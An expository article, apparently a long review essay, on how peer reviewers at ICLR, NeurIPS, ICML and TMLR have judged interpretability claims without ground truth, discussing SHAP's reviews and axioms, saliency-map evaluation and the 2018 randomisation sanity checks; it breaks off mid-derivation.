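# How peer reviewers have judged interpretability claims that lack ground truth

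## Public peer reviews and the missing ground truth

Interpretability researchers study how trained machine learning models arrive at their outputs. A neural network computes its answers with millions or billions of numbers set during training, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading them one by one. Researchers therefore build methods that turn part of the computation into something people can follow, such as a picture or a diagram. A researcher who publishes one is making a claim about the model. Peer reviewers, the researchers who assess a paper before a conference or journal accepts or rejects it, have to judge whether that claim holds. Several of the main machine learning venues put these reviews online, so anyone can look up what evidence reviewers wanted from a well-known interpretability paper and what they accepted.

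### One picture and what it claims

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) uses images that pair two photographs, such as a cup of espresso and a baboon. If an image classifier answers "espresso" when given this pair, a person who wants to know why can compute a saliency map, a heat map whose bright spots mark the pixels that mattered to the answer.

The plainest recipe for one is a derivative. The classifier $M$ takes an image $x$ and returns a score for each class it knows. The saliency map is the slope of the highest score with respect to the image:

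$$S(x; M) = \frac{\partial \max_j M(x)_j}{\partial x}$$

Attribution methods estimate how much each input feature (a pixel, a word, a patient's age) contributed to one prediction. Saliency maps are the version used for images. A saliency map is the same size as the image, and a large value at a pixel means that a small change there would change the model's score a lot.

If the bright pixels cover the cup but not the baboon, whoever publishes the map is claiming that the network answered "espresso" because of the cup. This is an interpretability claim because it concerns what happened inside the model, and it could be false even though the answer was right.

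Such a map is hard to check because nobody has a record of which pixels the network relied on. The classifier's answer does have a ground truth, meaning an independently known correct answer, because the people who assembled the data know what the photographs show. A person could outline the cup by hand, but the outline only shows where the cup is, and the network may have used the saucer or the colour of the table. A map's visual appeal doesn't show that it is accurate either. A popular variant called guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, and its maps are more attractive than the plain ones, but Yona and Greenfeld remark that there is no clear sense in which they are better.

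Researchers have since made larger claims that also lack ground truth. Some are about circuits, which are small sets of model components said to carry out one behaviour. Others are about the features found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output) as a few active features out of many. Researchers then attach a meaning to each feature. There is no list of a language model's true circuits or features to check these claims against.

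### Faithful or merely convincing

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility is the degree to which it looks right to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a hypothetical system that explains a language model's answers by highlighting words in the text. When the model is right, the system highlights random content words, and when the model is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users believe the answers that come with sensible-looking highlights, so they do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. In real cases, Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge will see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and take the explanation for the model's reasoning.

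They conclude from this that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model that well they would not need the explanation. They also rule out human-made answer keys, since those record what the model ought to do, and an explanation has to account for the model's mistakes as well. This is hard to argue with for ordinary models, but it is a bit too sweeping as a general rule, because researchers can sometimes build an artificial case in which they know the answer.

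Jacovi and Goldberg also think that much of the criticism in the field sets an impossible standard. An explanation loses information because it simplifies the model, so some input will always expose a mismatch. Showing that a method is unfaithful somewhere is therefore easy and, in their view, unproductive. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which tasks and on which inputs. In peer review, authors can try to measure how often a method goes wrong, but they can't satisfy a reviewer who wants proof that it is always faithful.

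### What authors offer instead

With no ground truth to hand, authors of interpretability papers fall back on substitutes:

- Visual inspection. The authors print some examples, and readers judge whether the highlighted regions make sense.
- Axioms. The authors write down properties that any acceptable attribution should have, for instance that the scores of all the features add up to the change in output they are meant to explain, and prove that their method has these properties.
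- Sanity checks. These are tests that any valid explanation should pass, such as changing when random weights replace the trained ones, so that failing disqualifies a method but passing proves little.
- Deletion metrics. The authors remove the features that the explanation marks as important and measure how far the model's performance falls. Jacovi and Goldberg group such tests under the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, which they do not necessarily endorse.
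- Models or data built so that the answer is known. The authors design a task that a model can only solve by using one particular part of the input, then see whether the explanation points there.
- Human studies. People rate explanations, or use them to do a task, and the authors report the ratings or the performance.
- Interventions on the model. The authors change something inside the network and watch the output; in activation patching, they replace an internal activation with one from another input.

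The espresso and the baboon come from a task of this kind built by Yona and Greenfeld. They sorted ten kinds of object into two groups of five, with espresso, acorns and gondolas in the first and baboons, woks and payphones in the second. Each image combined one picture from each group, in random positions, and the correct label was always the object from the first group. A network that does well has to use the espresso and ignore the baboon, so the right saliency map is known in advance. They fine-tuned a standard network until it reached about 77% accuracy on held-out images. In the examples they show, the trained network's maps highlight only the espresso, while the maps of networks without this training highlight both halves.

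This is about as close as saliency maps get to having a ground truth, but it is imperfect. The network was only 77% accurate, so it had not fully learned the rule that determines the correct map. More seriously, a method that works on spliced pairs may not work on ordinary photographs, where people want to use it and nobody knows the correct map.

### What the field was telling itself in 2017

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that there was little consensus on what interpretability is or how to measure it. Some researchers showed that a system was useful and concluded that it must be interpretable. Others declared a class of models interpretable, short decision lists for example, and then competed to build the best model in the class. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought both habits leaned on a notion of "you'll know it when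 you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation, which reviewers later cited:

- Application-grounded evaluation uses real people on the real task. If a system is supposed to help doctors diagnose patients, then doctors should diagnose patients with it, and the comparison to beat is how much an explanation written by another human helps them.
- Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people and simplifies the task, so that lay participants can do it cheaply. They might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, or say what would have to change for the model to answer differently.
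- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A formal quantity such as sparsity stands in for the quality of the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered it most appropriate once experiments with people had already validated the quantity, though they also allowed it for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme orders experiments by how close they come to actual use, not by how much they reveal about the model, and a reviewer who cites it can easily miss this. They define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and by that definition a study with people is the natural test. But Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation-highlighting system would do well in an application-grounded study. A reviewer who asks for a user study and one who asks for a check against the model may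 both say they want rigour, but an author can satisfy either without getting closer to satisfying the other.

Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, was blunter. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), he objected that many papers proclaim interpretability "axiomatically", by which he meant that they simply assert it. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), presented at a symposium held with that year's NIPS conference, he wrote that authors sometimes support their claim to interpretability with nothing more than "an appealing visualization". He gave no count or examples, so this is one insider's impression. He also wrote that machine learning conferences will publish a paper that offers a supposedly interpretable algorithm, but not one that examines the foundations of such claims. If he was right, the reviews should show that preference.

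### From submission to decision

Most machine learning research appears at annual conferences, which review full papers much as journals do in other sciences. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the largest, and its review process is typical. The author guidelines for the current cycle, ICLR 2027, required authors to upload their papers by 16 September 2026 to OpenReview, a website that hosts submissions and their reviews. Reviewing is double blind, meaning authors and reviewers don't learn each other's names. If a paper breaks the rules, the organisers can reject it without review, which is called a desk rejection.

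Each remaining paper typically goes to three or four reviewers, who summarize it, list its strengths and weaknesses, score it and recommend acceptance or rejection. ICLR's 2026 reviewer guide lists four questions for them to answer, including whether the paper supports its claims with correct and scientifically rigorous results. Reviewers may ask for new experiments only if these are limited in scope and help validate what is already in the paper. They could therefore ask for an extra deletion test in an interpretability paper, but probably not for a study with radiologists.

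The reviews for the 2027 conference came out on 29 October, and authors had until 11 November to submit a written reply, called a rebuttal. Reviewers and area chairs then had three weeks to confer in private. An area chair is a senior reviewer who oversees a batch of papers and writes a meta-review, a summary with a recommendation, for each. Decisions are due on 9 December. A review thread is the published record of one submission, with its reviews, author replies, later comments and decision.

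Conferences differ on whether authors can revise a paper during the discussion, which affects what a reader can learn from the thread. ICLR lets authors upload a revised paper, so a reader can compare versions and see what changed in response to the reviewers' objections. The main track handbook of NeurIPS (2026) allows a reply of up to 10,000 characters to each review, including new results, but no revised paper. ICML also banned revisions in 2025. At those two conferences, a reader has to compare the final version with what the authors promised in the rebuttal.

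Discussions between reviewers and the area chair are private everywhere, so the meta-review is often the only stated reason for a decision. Some meta-reviews contain very little. One that NeurIPS (2019) posted is two sentences long, acknowledging that a couple of the reviews were short and citing the paper's novel ideas, its supporting experiments and the reviewers' agreement on acceptance. Scores don't reliably explain decisions either. ICML told its authors in 2025 that the average score does not directly indicate the outcome, because area chairs weigh the text and the discussion, and reviewers of the same paper often disagree anyway. A reader who wants to know what a reviewer thought therefore has to rely on what that reviewer wrote, because it can't be inferred from the decision.

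### Who publishes what

In *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025) classify venues as fully open, partially open or closed, based mostly on what happens to rejected papers.

ICLR makes its anonymous reviews public. For rejected papers, the reviews, comments and submitted versions stay online, as do papers withdrawn after the deadline. The guidelines list the reviews as publicly visible from 29 October but also mention a public release after the decisions, so the timing is unclear. ICLR has followed this practice throughout the period since 2017. Paper Copilot, a website that compiles conference statistics, has review scores for 245 rejected submissions to ICLR 2017 and 496 to ICLR 2018.

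The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, called NIPS until 2018) changed its reviewing software in 2021. Before then, it posted the reviews of accepted papers beside the papers on its proceedings site. In 2018, NeurIPS told its reviewers that reviews and meta-reviews would become public after the decisions, without the reviewers' names, and it repeated this in 2020. Rejected papers have no page in the proceedings, so their reviews never appeared there.

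NeurIPS moved to OpenReview in 2021. In *NeurIPS 2021*, the four programme chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), announced that reviews, meta-reviews and author responses for accepted papers would be public, and that rejected papers would stay hidden unless their authors chose within two weeks to reveal them. They wrote that full openness would discourage people from submitting half-finished work, but that keeping rejections private spares junior researchers from discouraging and potentially harmful public criticism. The 2026 handbook keeps the same rule.

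According to Rao and colleagues, until 2025 only the authors and the people handling a paper could see its reviews at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In its 2025 guidance, ICML described the publication of reviews for accepted papers as "new this year", with an opt-in for rejected ones. An interpretability paper submitted to ICML between 2017 and 2024 therefore has no official public ICML reviews, whether or not it was accepted.

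The journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) began taking submissions in March 2022 (Hadsell, Cho and Larochelle, 2022, *TMLR is now accepting submissions*). Under its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, a paper becomes public once an action editor, similar to an area chair, has assigned reviewers. The reviews become public once all of them are submitted, and rejected papers stay public. TMLR also has an unusual standard for acceptance. It tells editors to accept a paper if accurate, convincing and clear evidence supports its claims and some of the journal's readers would be interested, even if the contribution is modest. TMLR therefore asks reviewers to assess evidence about as directly as any venue does.

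### The objections nobody can read

Nearly every objection visible in the NeurIPS and ICML records was therefore made to a paper that was accepted anyway. Suppose reviewers complain that two saliency papers lack a user study, and the conference accepts one and rejects the other. The public can read the complaint about the accepted paper, but only the rejected paper's authors and the committee can read the other. Somebody who read every public NeurIPS thread on interpretability would think reviewers more lenient than they were, and could not tell which missing evidence had led to rejection.

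The opt-in does little to fix this. For NeurIPS 2021, Paper Copilot's *neurips 2021 statistics* lists 9,122 submissions, 2,334 acceptances and only 133 rejected papers whose authors made them public. Its *ICML 2025 Venue Overview* lists 12,107 submissions, 3,260 acceptances and 162 public rejections. Each year's public rejections make up about 2% of the papers that were not accepted. They may also be unrepresentative. The chairs who introduced the option at NeurIPS described it as a way for authors to expose problems with the review process, so authors who felt wronged may well have used it more than authors who thought the reviewers had a point.

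Evidence about why papers are rejected therefore comes mainly from ICLR and TMLR, and ICLR is also affected by selection, at submission. Rao and colleagues surveyed 2,385 authors, reviewers and organisers in 2025, and about 30% said they sometimes avoid submitting to fully open conferences. Of the 411 who explained why, 235 said they feared that a visible rejection would bias the next set of reviewers. The survey went to people involved in ICLR 2025, so it probably missed those who avoid the conference altogether, and the true share could be higher.

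Openness may also change what reviewers write. About a third of the reviewers in the survey feared that someone could identify them from a published review, and some said they toned reviews down to avoid public fights. But roughly half agreed that possible publication made them want to write a better review. Rao and colleagues also had an AI system annotate 4,244 reviews from two conferences. The ICLR 2023 reviews scored about 6.5% higher on correctness and 2.2% higher on completeness than the NeurIPS 2022 reviews. These differences are small and the conferences vary in other ways, so the scores are not a strong reason to trust one venue's reviews over the other's.

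The most recent ICLR threads need particular care. Submissions have grown from 490 in 2017 to 19,525, and ICLR (2026) reported 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers. It ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which ones both flagged as entirely machine-written. During the discussion period, a user exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large part of the submissions. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. ICLR froze the discussion, restored every score to its value before the rebuttals, and asked newly assigned area chairs to work out how each discussion would have ended. The scores on those threads therefore leave out any changes that the authors' replies had produced.

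## How two feature-attribution papers were reviewed at NIPS 2017

In 2017, NIPS accepted two papers on attribution methods that relied on different kinds of support. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which became one of the most widely used attribution methods, and relied mainly on a theorem. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) relied on benchmark scores and pictures. The public reviews of both papers show which weaknesses reviewers noticed but were willing to accept.

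### How SHAP divides up a prediction

Lundberg and Lee start from the observation that six existing methods explain a prediction in the same form. For one input at a time, each of them replaces the model with a sum:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

Here $M$ is the number of features, $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, $\phi_i$ is the credit that feature $i$ receives, and $\phi_0$ is a starting value. Lundberg and Lee call any method of this form an additive feature attribution method. If a bank's model gives an applicant a score of 70, such a method might report a starting value of 50, plus 30 for income and minus 10 for debts.

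One of the six was LIME. It makes many copies of the input with some features switched off, or whole patches of neighbouring pixels if the input is an image. It then runs the model on each copy and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each coefficient in the linear model is the credit given to one feature. The weights on the copies are chosen by judgement, and different weights give different credits.

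Lundberg and Lee wanted a principled choice and took one from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group might share what its members earn together. Let $F$ be the set of all players and $v(S)$ the payoff that a subset $S$ can earn. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Suppose the players arrive one at a time in random order. Each player's value is the average amount the payoff rises when they arrive. For example, three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and together they win $1 for each question the best of them got right. The first man adds $5 if he arrives before the second and $1 if he arrives after, so he gets $3. The second adds $4 if he arrives before the first and nothing if he arrives after, so he gets $2. The third adds nothing and gets nothing. SHAP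 treats features as players, and the payoff $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known.

### A theorem, two stories and some digits

The paper's main argument for this choice is that three properties single it out:

- Local accuracy. The starting value and the credits add up to the model's actual output.
- Missingness. A feature that is absent from the input gets no credit.
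- Consistency. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are doing, that feature's credit doesn't fall.

According to Lundberg and Lee's first theorem, only one additive feature-attribution method satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency, and the credits it assigns to features are the Shapley values. They concluded that any additive method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency.

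They also compared SHAP's answers with people's. Through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, they asked 52 people to divide the winnings in the story of the three men. They told another 30 people about a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither, and asked them to divide the score of 2 between the two symptoms. The most common human answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a method that passes credit backwards through a neural network by comparing each unit with a reference value.

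This is a weaker test than it looks. Any method that treats fever and cough alike and divides exactly 2 points between them must give 1 to each, so the sickness score barely separates SHAP from other sensible methods. Although the participants knew both models completely, there was no correct answer to check theirs against, because how much of a $5 prize each man deserves isn't a fact about the model. Lundberg and Lee said that their test assumes good explanations agree with those of people who understand the model, which makes it a test of plausibility.

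The third piece of evidence was a small test, based on a deletion metric, of a network that classifies handwritten digits. The test used each method to select 20% of the pixels to erase to turn an 8 into a 3. Over 20 random images, the methods closer to Shapley values shifted the network's odds further.

Lundberg and Lee also made a claim that did have a ground truth. They worked out which weights would make LIME's regression return Shapley values, and called the resulting method Kernel SHAP. A computer can calculate the exact Shapley values for a small model, so it is possible to measure how quickly an estimate approaches them. Kernel SHAP came close to the exact values with far fewer runs of the model than earlier sampling methods.

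### What the three reviewers made of it

NIPS's review page for *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) has three reviews but no scores, rebuttal or meta-review. Reviewer 1 wrote by far the longest and most critical review but still recommended acceptance. The reviewer praised a "novel and sound theoretical framework" in a field where most methods were ad hoc, and called Kernel SHAP a very significant contribution. The reviewer also counted it as a strength that DeepLIFT's creators had already improved their method because of early versions of the paper, probably including *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016). That is evidence of influence, but only weak evidence that SHAP describes a model correctly.

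Reviewer 1 disputed the claim that the theorem made SHAP the best explanation, calling it "contentious", and said that the authors had chosen the two stories to favour SHAP. As a counterexample, the reviewer described a filter, a unit in an image network that outputs zero unless the image matches a pattern closely enough. When the output is zero, a person might say that no pixel mattered, but SHAP may give positive credit to the pixels that resemble the pattern and negative credit to the rest, even if the image is white noise.

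A two-pixel version, which is not in the review, shows why. Let each pixel independently be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the filter output 1 only if both are 1, so its average output is 1/4. If the first pixel is 1 and the second is 0, the output is 0, and local accuracy requires the credits to add up to −1/4. SHAP gives +1/8 to the first pixel and −3/8 to the second. A person might give both pixels zero credit, but that would violate local accuracy, the first of the three properties. The theorem and the appeal to intuition therefore conflict here, although the paper presents them as supporting each other. Reviewer 2 briefly made a related complaint, that local accuracy "seems too restrictive".

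The most concrete error that the NIPS reviews caught was in Max SHAP, a fast algorithm for assigning credit to the inputs of units that output their largest input. Reviewer 1 considered two inputs, 10 and 6, with reference values (the values they take when absent) of 9 and 0. With both absent, the maximum is 9. Switching on the first input raises the maximum to 10, whether or not the second is on. Switching on the second moves it from 0 to 6, which never changes the maximum because the first is always at least 9. The correct credits are therefore 1 and 0. The algorithm gave the second input a credit of 3 because it compared that input only with its own reference and halved the difference of 6, as there were two inputs. (The review mistakenly gives the total difference as 10 instead of 1.) Reviewer 1 suspected that the authors had only tested cases in which all inputs had the same reference.

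Reviewer 1 also found the proof for Kernel SHAP incomplete. The authors had supplied code that checked it on functions of up to ten inputs. The reviewer expected the code to compare the coefficients in the two formulas, which would have settled the matter for every function of that size. Instead, it compared the final values for one particular model, and it called several routines that the authors had left out. Reviewer 1 also asked why LIME was missing from the digit comparison. The authors had objected that LIME's standard software works on patches, but LIME and Kernel SHAP differ only in their weights, so the reviewer couldn't see why they hadn't adapted their own code.

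After the rebuttal, Reviewer 1 added one line saying that the authors had addressed the concerns and corrected the issues. The published digit comparison does include LIME, modified to treat each pixel as its own patch. The paper changed less in response to the reviewer's objection to the superiority claim. The human comparison still consists of two small stories, the main text doesn't discuss the filter, and Lundberg and Lee write that SHAP agrees better with intuition "as might be expected".

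Reviewer 2 asked for a "sanity check": if a model is already interpretable, with features that are 0 or 1, the method should return the same model. SHAP doesn't do this for a linear model with weights $w_i$ and independent features, because it gives each feature a credit of $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$. Suppose a model adds 4 points if an applicant ticks a box, and half of all applicants tick it. SHAP credits the tick with 2 points instead of 4, because it compares the applicant with the average one. That comparison is defensible, though it answers a different question. But the published formula also contains a mistake. It sets the starting value to the model's constant term, here 0, so the total comes to 2 when the output is 4. The starting value should include the average contribution of the features. Reviewer 2 asked about the average in this formula but didn't mention that the credits fail to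 add up, and the mistake is still in the published paper.

Reviewer 3 called the paper "technically sound with detailed proofs" and mostly wanted more detail, including on how accuracy trades off against computing cost.

None of the three mentions a problem with the uniqueness theorem. Young's original 1985 result in game theory also assumed symmetry, meaning that two players who always contribute equally get equal shares. Lundberg and Lee said that they could drop this assumption because consistency implies it. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, van Batenburg's 2025 bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, showed that it doesn't. If a model outputs 3 when two features are both present, 1 when only one is, and 0 when neither is, the Shapley values are 1.5 each. A different method, which always removes the first feature first, gives that feature 2 because the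 output drops from 3 to 1, and gives the second feature the remaining 1. This method also has all three properties, so the theorem is false as stated.

Van Batenburg also found that the formula printed in the theorem is wrong, and gives an example where its credits add up to 1 instead of 2. His repair restores the symmetry condition and applies the conditions only to features that are present. Few users would object to symmetry, so the repair adds little restriction in practice. Still, the theorem was the paper's main evidence, and by van Batenburg's count the paper had more than 29,000 citations when he wrote.

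### A borderline paper without a theorem

Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network, the masking model, to produce a saliency map in a single pass, at more than a hundred images per second. It learns to mark a small, smooth region that is necessary and sufficient for the classifier to recognise the object. They printed example masks, judged that theirs clearly outperformed the alternatives, and also reported two scores.

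The researchers first scored the masks on localisation. They drew the tightest box around each mask and counted an error if it didn't overlap enough with a box that a person had drawn around the object. For one standard classifier, the error rate was 36.9%, against 38.7% for the best earlier method. A centred box covering half the image, regardless of the image's content, had an error rate of 46.3%, which was lower than the rates for two published methods.

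The second was a metric of their own. They cropped the image to the box, enlarged the crop to the size the classifier expects, and computed

$$s = \log \max(a, 0.05) - \log p$$

where $a$ is the crop's share of the image area and $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the right class. Lower is better. Their masks averaged 0.318, the human-drawn boxes 0.284 and the central box 0.645.

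In NIPS's published reviews of *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017), Reviewer 1 called the paper borderline and wouldn't have objected to either decision. The reviewer's main complaint was that "the saliency is only indirectly measured". If a classifier needs the surroundings to recognise an object, a good saliency map won't coincide with the object, so localisation is a poor measure of the map's quality. Dabkowski and Gal give an example of this problem at the start of their paper. If polar bears are the only animals photographed in snow, a classifier can identify them from the snow alone. A map that correctly highlighted the snow would then count as a localisation error.

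The reviewer had a different worry about the second score, which was that a bad result could reflect a weakness in the classifier, because enlarging a small crop distorts its proportions and shows the object at a scale the classifier may not handle well. After the rebuttal, the reviewer wrote more firmly that the method suits only classifiers that cope with changes of scale and so, contrary to the paper's title, does not work for every black box. The reviewer also no longer knew which network's saliency the maps showed. (The review contrasts "the U-network" with "the masking network", but these are the same network, so one of the terms was presumably meant to refer to the classifier.) The reviewer considered the paper balanced enough to publish if the authors discussed these effects properly, but wrote that "if not it should not be published".

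The other two reviews were milder. Reviewer 2 found it interesting that the method worked so well and asked which objects the classifier recognised by their backgrounds, a question such a tool would be used to answer. Reviewer 3 asked about speed, small objects and a missing comparison, and said twice that they had not checked everything. NIPS published Dabkowski and Gal's paper.

The first reviewer of each paper saw that the evidence fell short of the claim. The SHAP reviewer accepted the paper anyway for its theory. Dabkowski and Gal had no theory to support their paper, and their reviewer made publication conditional on their acknowledging the limits of their measurements. Nobody in either thread asked for a test on a trained network whose reasoning was known in advance, or for a randomisation test, which other researchers proposed for saliency maps in 2018. Reviewer 2's question about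 linear models was the closest anyone came to requesting either test.

### Whether axioms can stand in for ground truth

An axiomatic argument works if everyone accepts the axioms and only one method satisfies them. Even with symmetry restored, SHAP's theorem applies only after someone chooses the payoff $v(S)$. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes two main ways to choose it, both with serious drawbacks.

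The conditional option averages the model's output over cases that share the known features. It can credit a feature that the model ignores if that feature is correlated with one the model uses. The interventional option fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones. It never credits an ignored feature, but it runs the model on impossible inputs. For example, if the third feature is always the product of the first two, this option will pair the first two with a third that isn't their product. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on real cases but not on the impossible ones, so the models look fair when explained with Kernel SHAP. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP by the conditional option but assumed independent features to compute it, which in effect gives the interventional option. None of the NIPS reviews mentions this.

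Under the conditional option, adding a duplicate feature can also change the credits. Suppose knowing features A and B together raises the expected output by 12, and knowing either alone changes nothing. Each gets 6. Now add a third feature, C, that is an exact copy of B. By the formulas that Kumar and colleagues derive, A gets 8 while B and C get 2 each, although the model behaves just as before on real data. An auditor interested in B would see its apparent influence cut to a third. One proposed remedy deliberately drops symmetry and adds causes before their effects. Van Batenburg's counterexample also uses a fixed order, so this seemingly technical point in the proof involves a choice that some researchers want to make differently.

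Other critics compared Shapley values with a logical notion of relevance. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can give credit to a feature that is irrelevant to a prediction and no credit to one that is relevant. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) keeps the Shapley value but redefines the payoff, which removes all the known failures of this kind. Those failures came from the payoff, which the Shapley axioms don't specify.

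In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and colleagues challenged two axioms, completeness and linearity. Completeness, which the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats as another name for efficiency, requires the credits to add up to the whole payoff, as local accuracy does. Linearity requires that if two models are added together, so are their credits. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a reference input to the actual one. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, any method with both properties can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves.

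A small example gives the flavour of the result. Let $x$ follow a standard normal distribution, and compare two models at $x = 1$:

$$f_1(x) = 2x \qquad\qquad f_2(x) = 2.5 - 2(x - 0.5)^2$$

Both models output 2 at this point and 0 on average, so local accuracy requires a credit of 2 for $x$ in both. But a small increase in $x$ raises the output of the first model and lowers that of the second, so a reader can't tell from the credit alone which way the output will move.

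The theorem shows only that these methods can fail. For a linear model the credits are informative, as the formula with the tick box shows. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticizes Bilodeau and colleagues for assuming complicated functions and offering only negative results. Its own theorems show that attribution fails even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, which is arguably a more serious problem. But they also show that crediting groups of features can work where crediting single features can't.

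SHAP's creators and two co-authors replied to the dispute over payoffs in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020). They argue that neither option is better in general and that the choice depends on the application. Someone who wants to know which inputs a model uses should want an explanation that is true to the model, while someone studying the relationships in the data may prefer one that also credits correlated features. This is a reasonable defence of SHAP as a tool against critics who treat one option as simply wrong. However, it gives up the idea that a few axioms determine the one right explanation, since the user now has to say what the explanation is for. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend defining the task first, and add that running the model repeatedly can then beat more elaborate attribution methods. For the two models above, it is enough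 to raise $x$ slightly and run each again.

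## The review of randomisation tests for saliency maps, 2018

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which NIPS accepted in 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues destroyed what a network had learned and checked whether its saliency maps changed. Maps that didn't change could hardly have been showing what the network had learned. Nobody had asked for this kind of test in the reviews of SHAP or of Dabkowski and Gal's masks. All three reviewers of *Sanity Checks* liked the idea, but they disagreed about whether the evidence was good enough, and the authors left some of their objections unanswered.

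### How slopes become pictures

Most of the methods in the study start from the gradient, the slope of a class score with respect to each pixel. Plain gradient maps are noisy, and slopes can mislead. Suppose a model outputs $x$ or 1, whichever is smaller, and the input is 2. A small change in $x$ makes no difference, so the slope is 0, even though the output would fall to 0 without $x$. Researchers have modified the gradient in several ways:

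- Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's slope by the pixel's value.
- Integrated Gradients moves in small steps from a reference image $r$, usually black, to the actual image $x$. It averages the slopes along the way and multiplies the average by how far each pixel moved:

$$\mathrm{credit}_i = (x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 S'_i\bigl(r + t\,(x - r)\bigr)\,dt$$

$S'_i$ is the slope of the class score with respect to pixel $i$. In the example above, with a reference of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The credit is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole output.
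- SmoothGrad makes many noisy copies of the image and averages their maps.
- Guided backpropagation changes how slopes travel back through the network. Most units in these networks are ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. The method lets a slope through a unit only if the unit was active and the slope is positive.
- GradCAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, which produces coarse grids $A^k$ that each record where in the image some pattern occurs. It weights each grid by $\alpha_k$, the average slope of the class score with respect to that grid, and keeps the positive part of the sum, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$.
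- Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM map by the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel, to get a sharper map.

### Scrambling the network

Adebayo and colleagues ran their first test on Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting with the layers nearest the output and continuing until no learned weights remained, and recomputed the maps at each stage. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained. They repeated both tests on small networks trained on MNIST, a set of white handwritten digits on black, and Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format.

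For the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until its answers matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. It could only do this by memorising them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

The researchers compared the maps by eye and numerically. Their main measure was the Spearman rank correlation, which shows how well two maps agree when their pixels are ranked by importance. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On ImageNet, they also used two measures of image similarity, the structural similarity index (SSIM) and a comparison of edge directions known as HOG. As a check, they compared a real gradient map with random noise, and all three measures were near zero.

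The gradient and GradCAM passed, because their maps changed when the weights or labels did. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed the weight test, because their maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was random. In one example, a network estimated a child's age from a bone X-ray. Its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map of a network with completely random weights, so a doctor would have learned nothing from it about the network's reasoning.

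In the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, a bird's outline remained visible after several blocks had been randomised, but the signs had become random, so pixels that had counted for the answer now often counted against it. The rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when the authors ignored the signs but fell to zero when they kept them. Both methods multiply by the input image, so the image stays visible even when the gradients are meaningless.

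GradCAM passed the tests less clearly than the paper's summary suggests. Its ImageNet maps after randomisation were about as similar to the originals, measured by SSIM, as those of the two methods that failed.

### The edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in an image, without using a model or training data. Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some saliency maps, and they meant this as a warning about judging maps by eye. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in a map may conclude that the network relied on the bird, even though any procedure that traces outlines would have produced a similar picture.

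They also tried to explain where the edges come from, using a network with a single 3 × 3 filter followed by ReLUs and a sum. The slope $g_p$ at a pixel $p$ is

$$g_p = \sum_{q \in N(p)} a_q\, w_{q-p}$$

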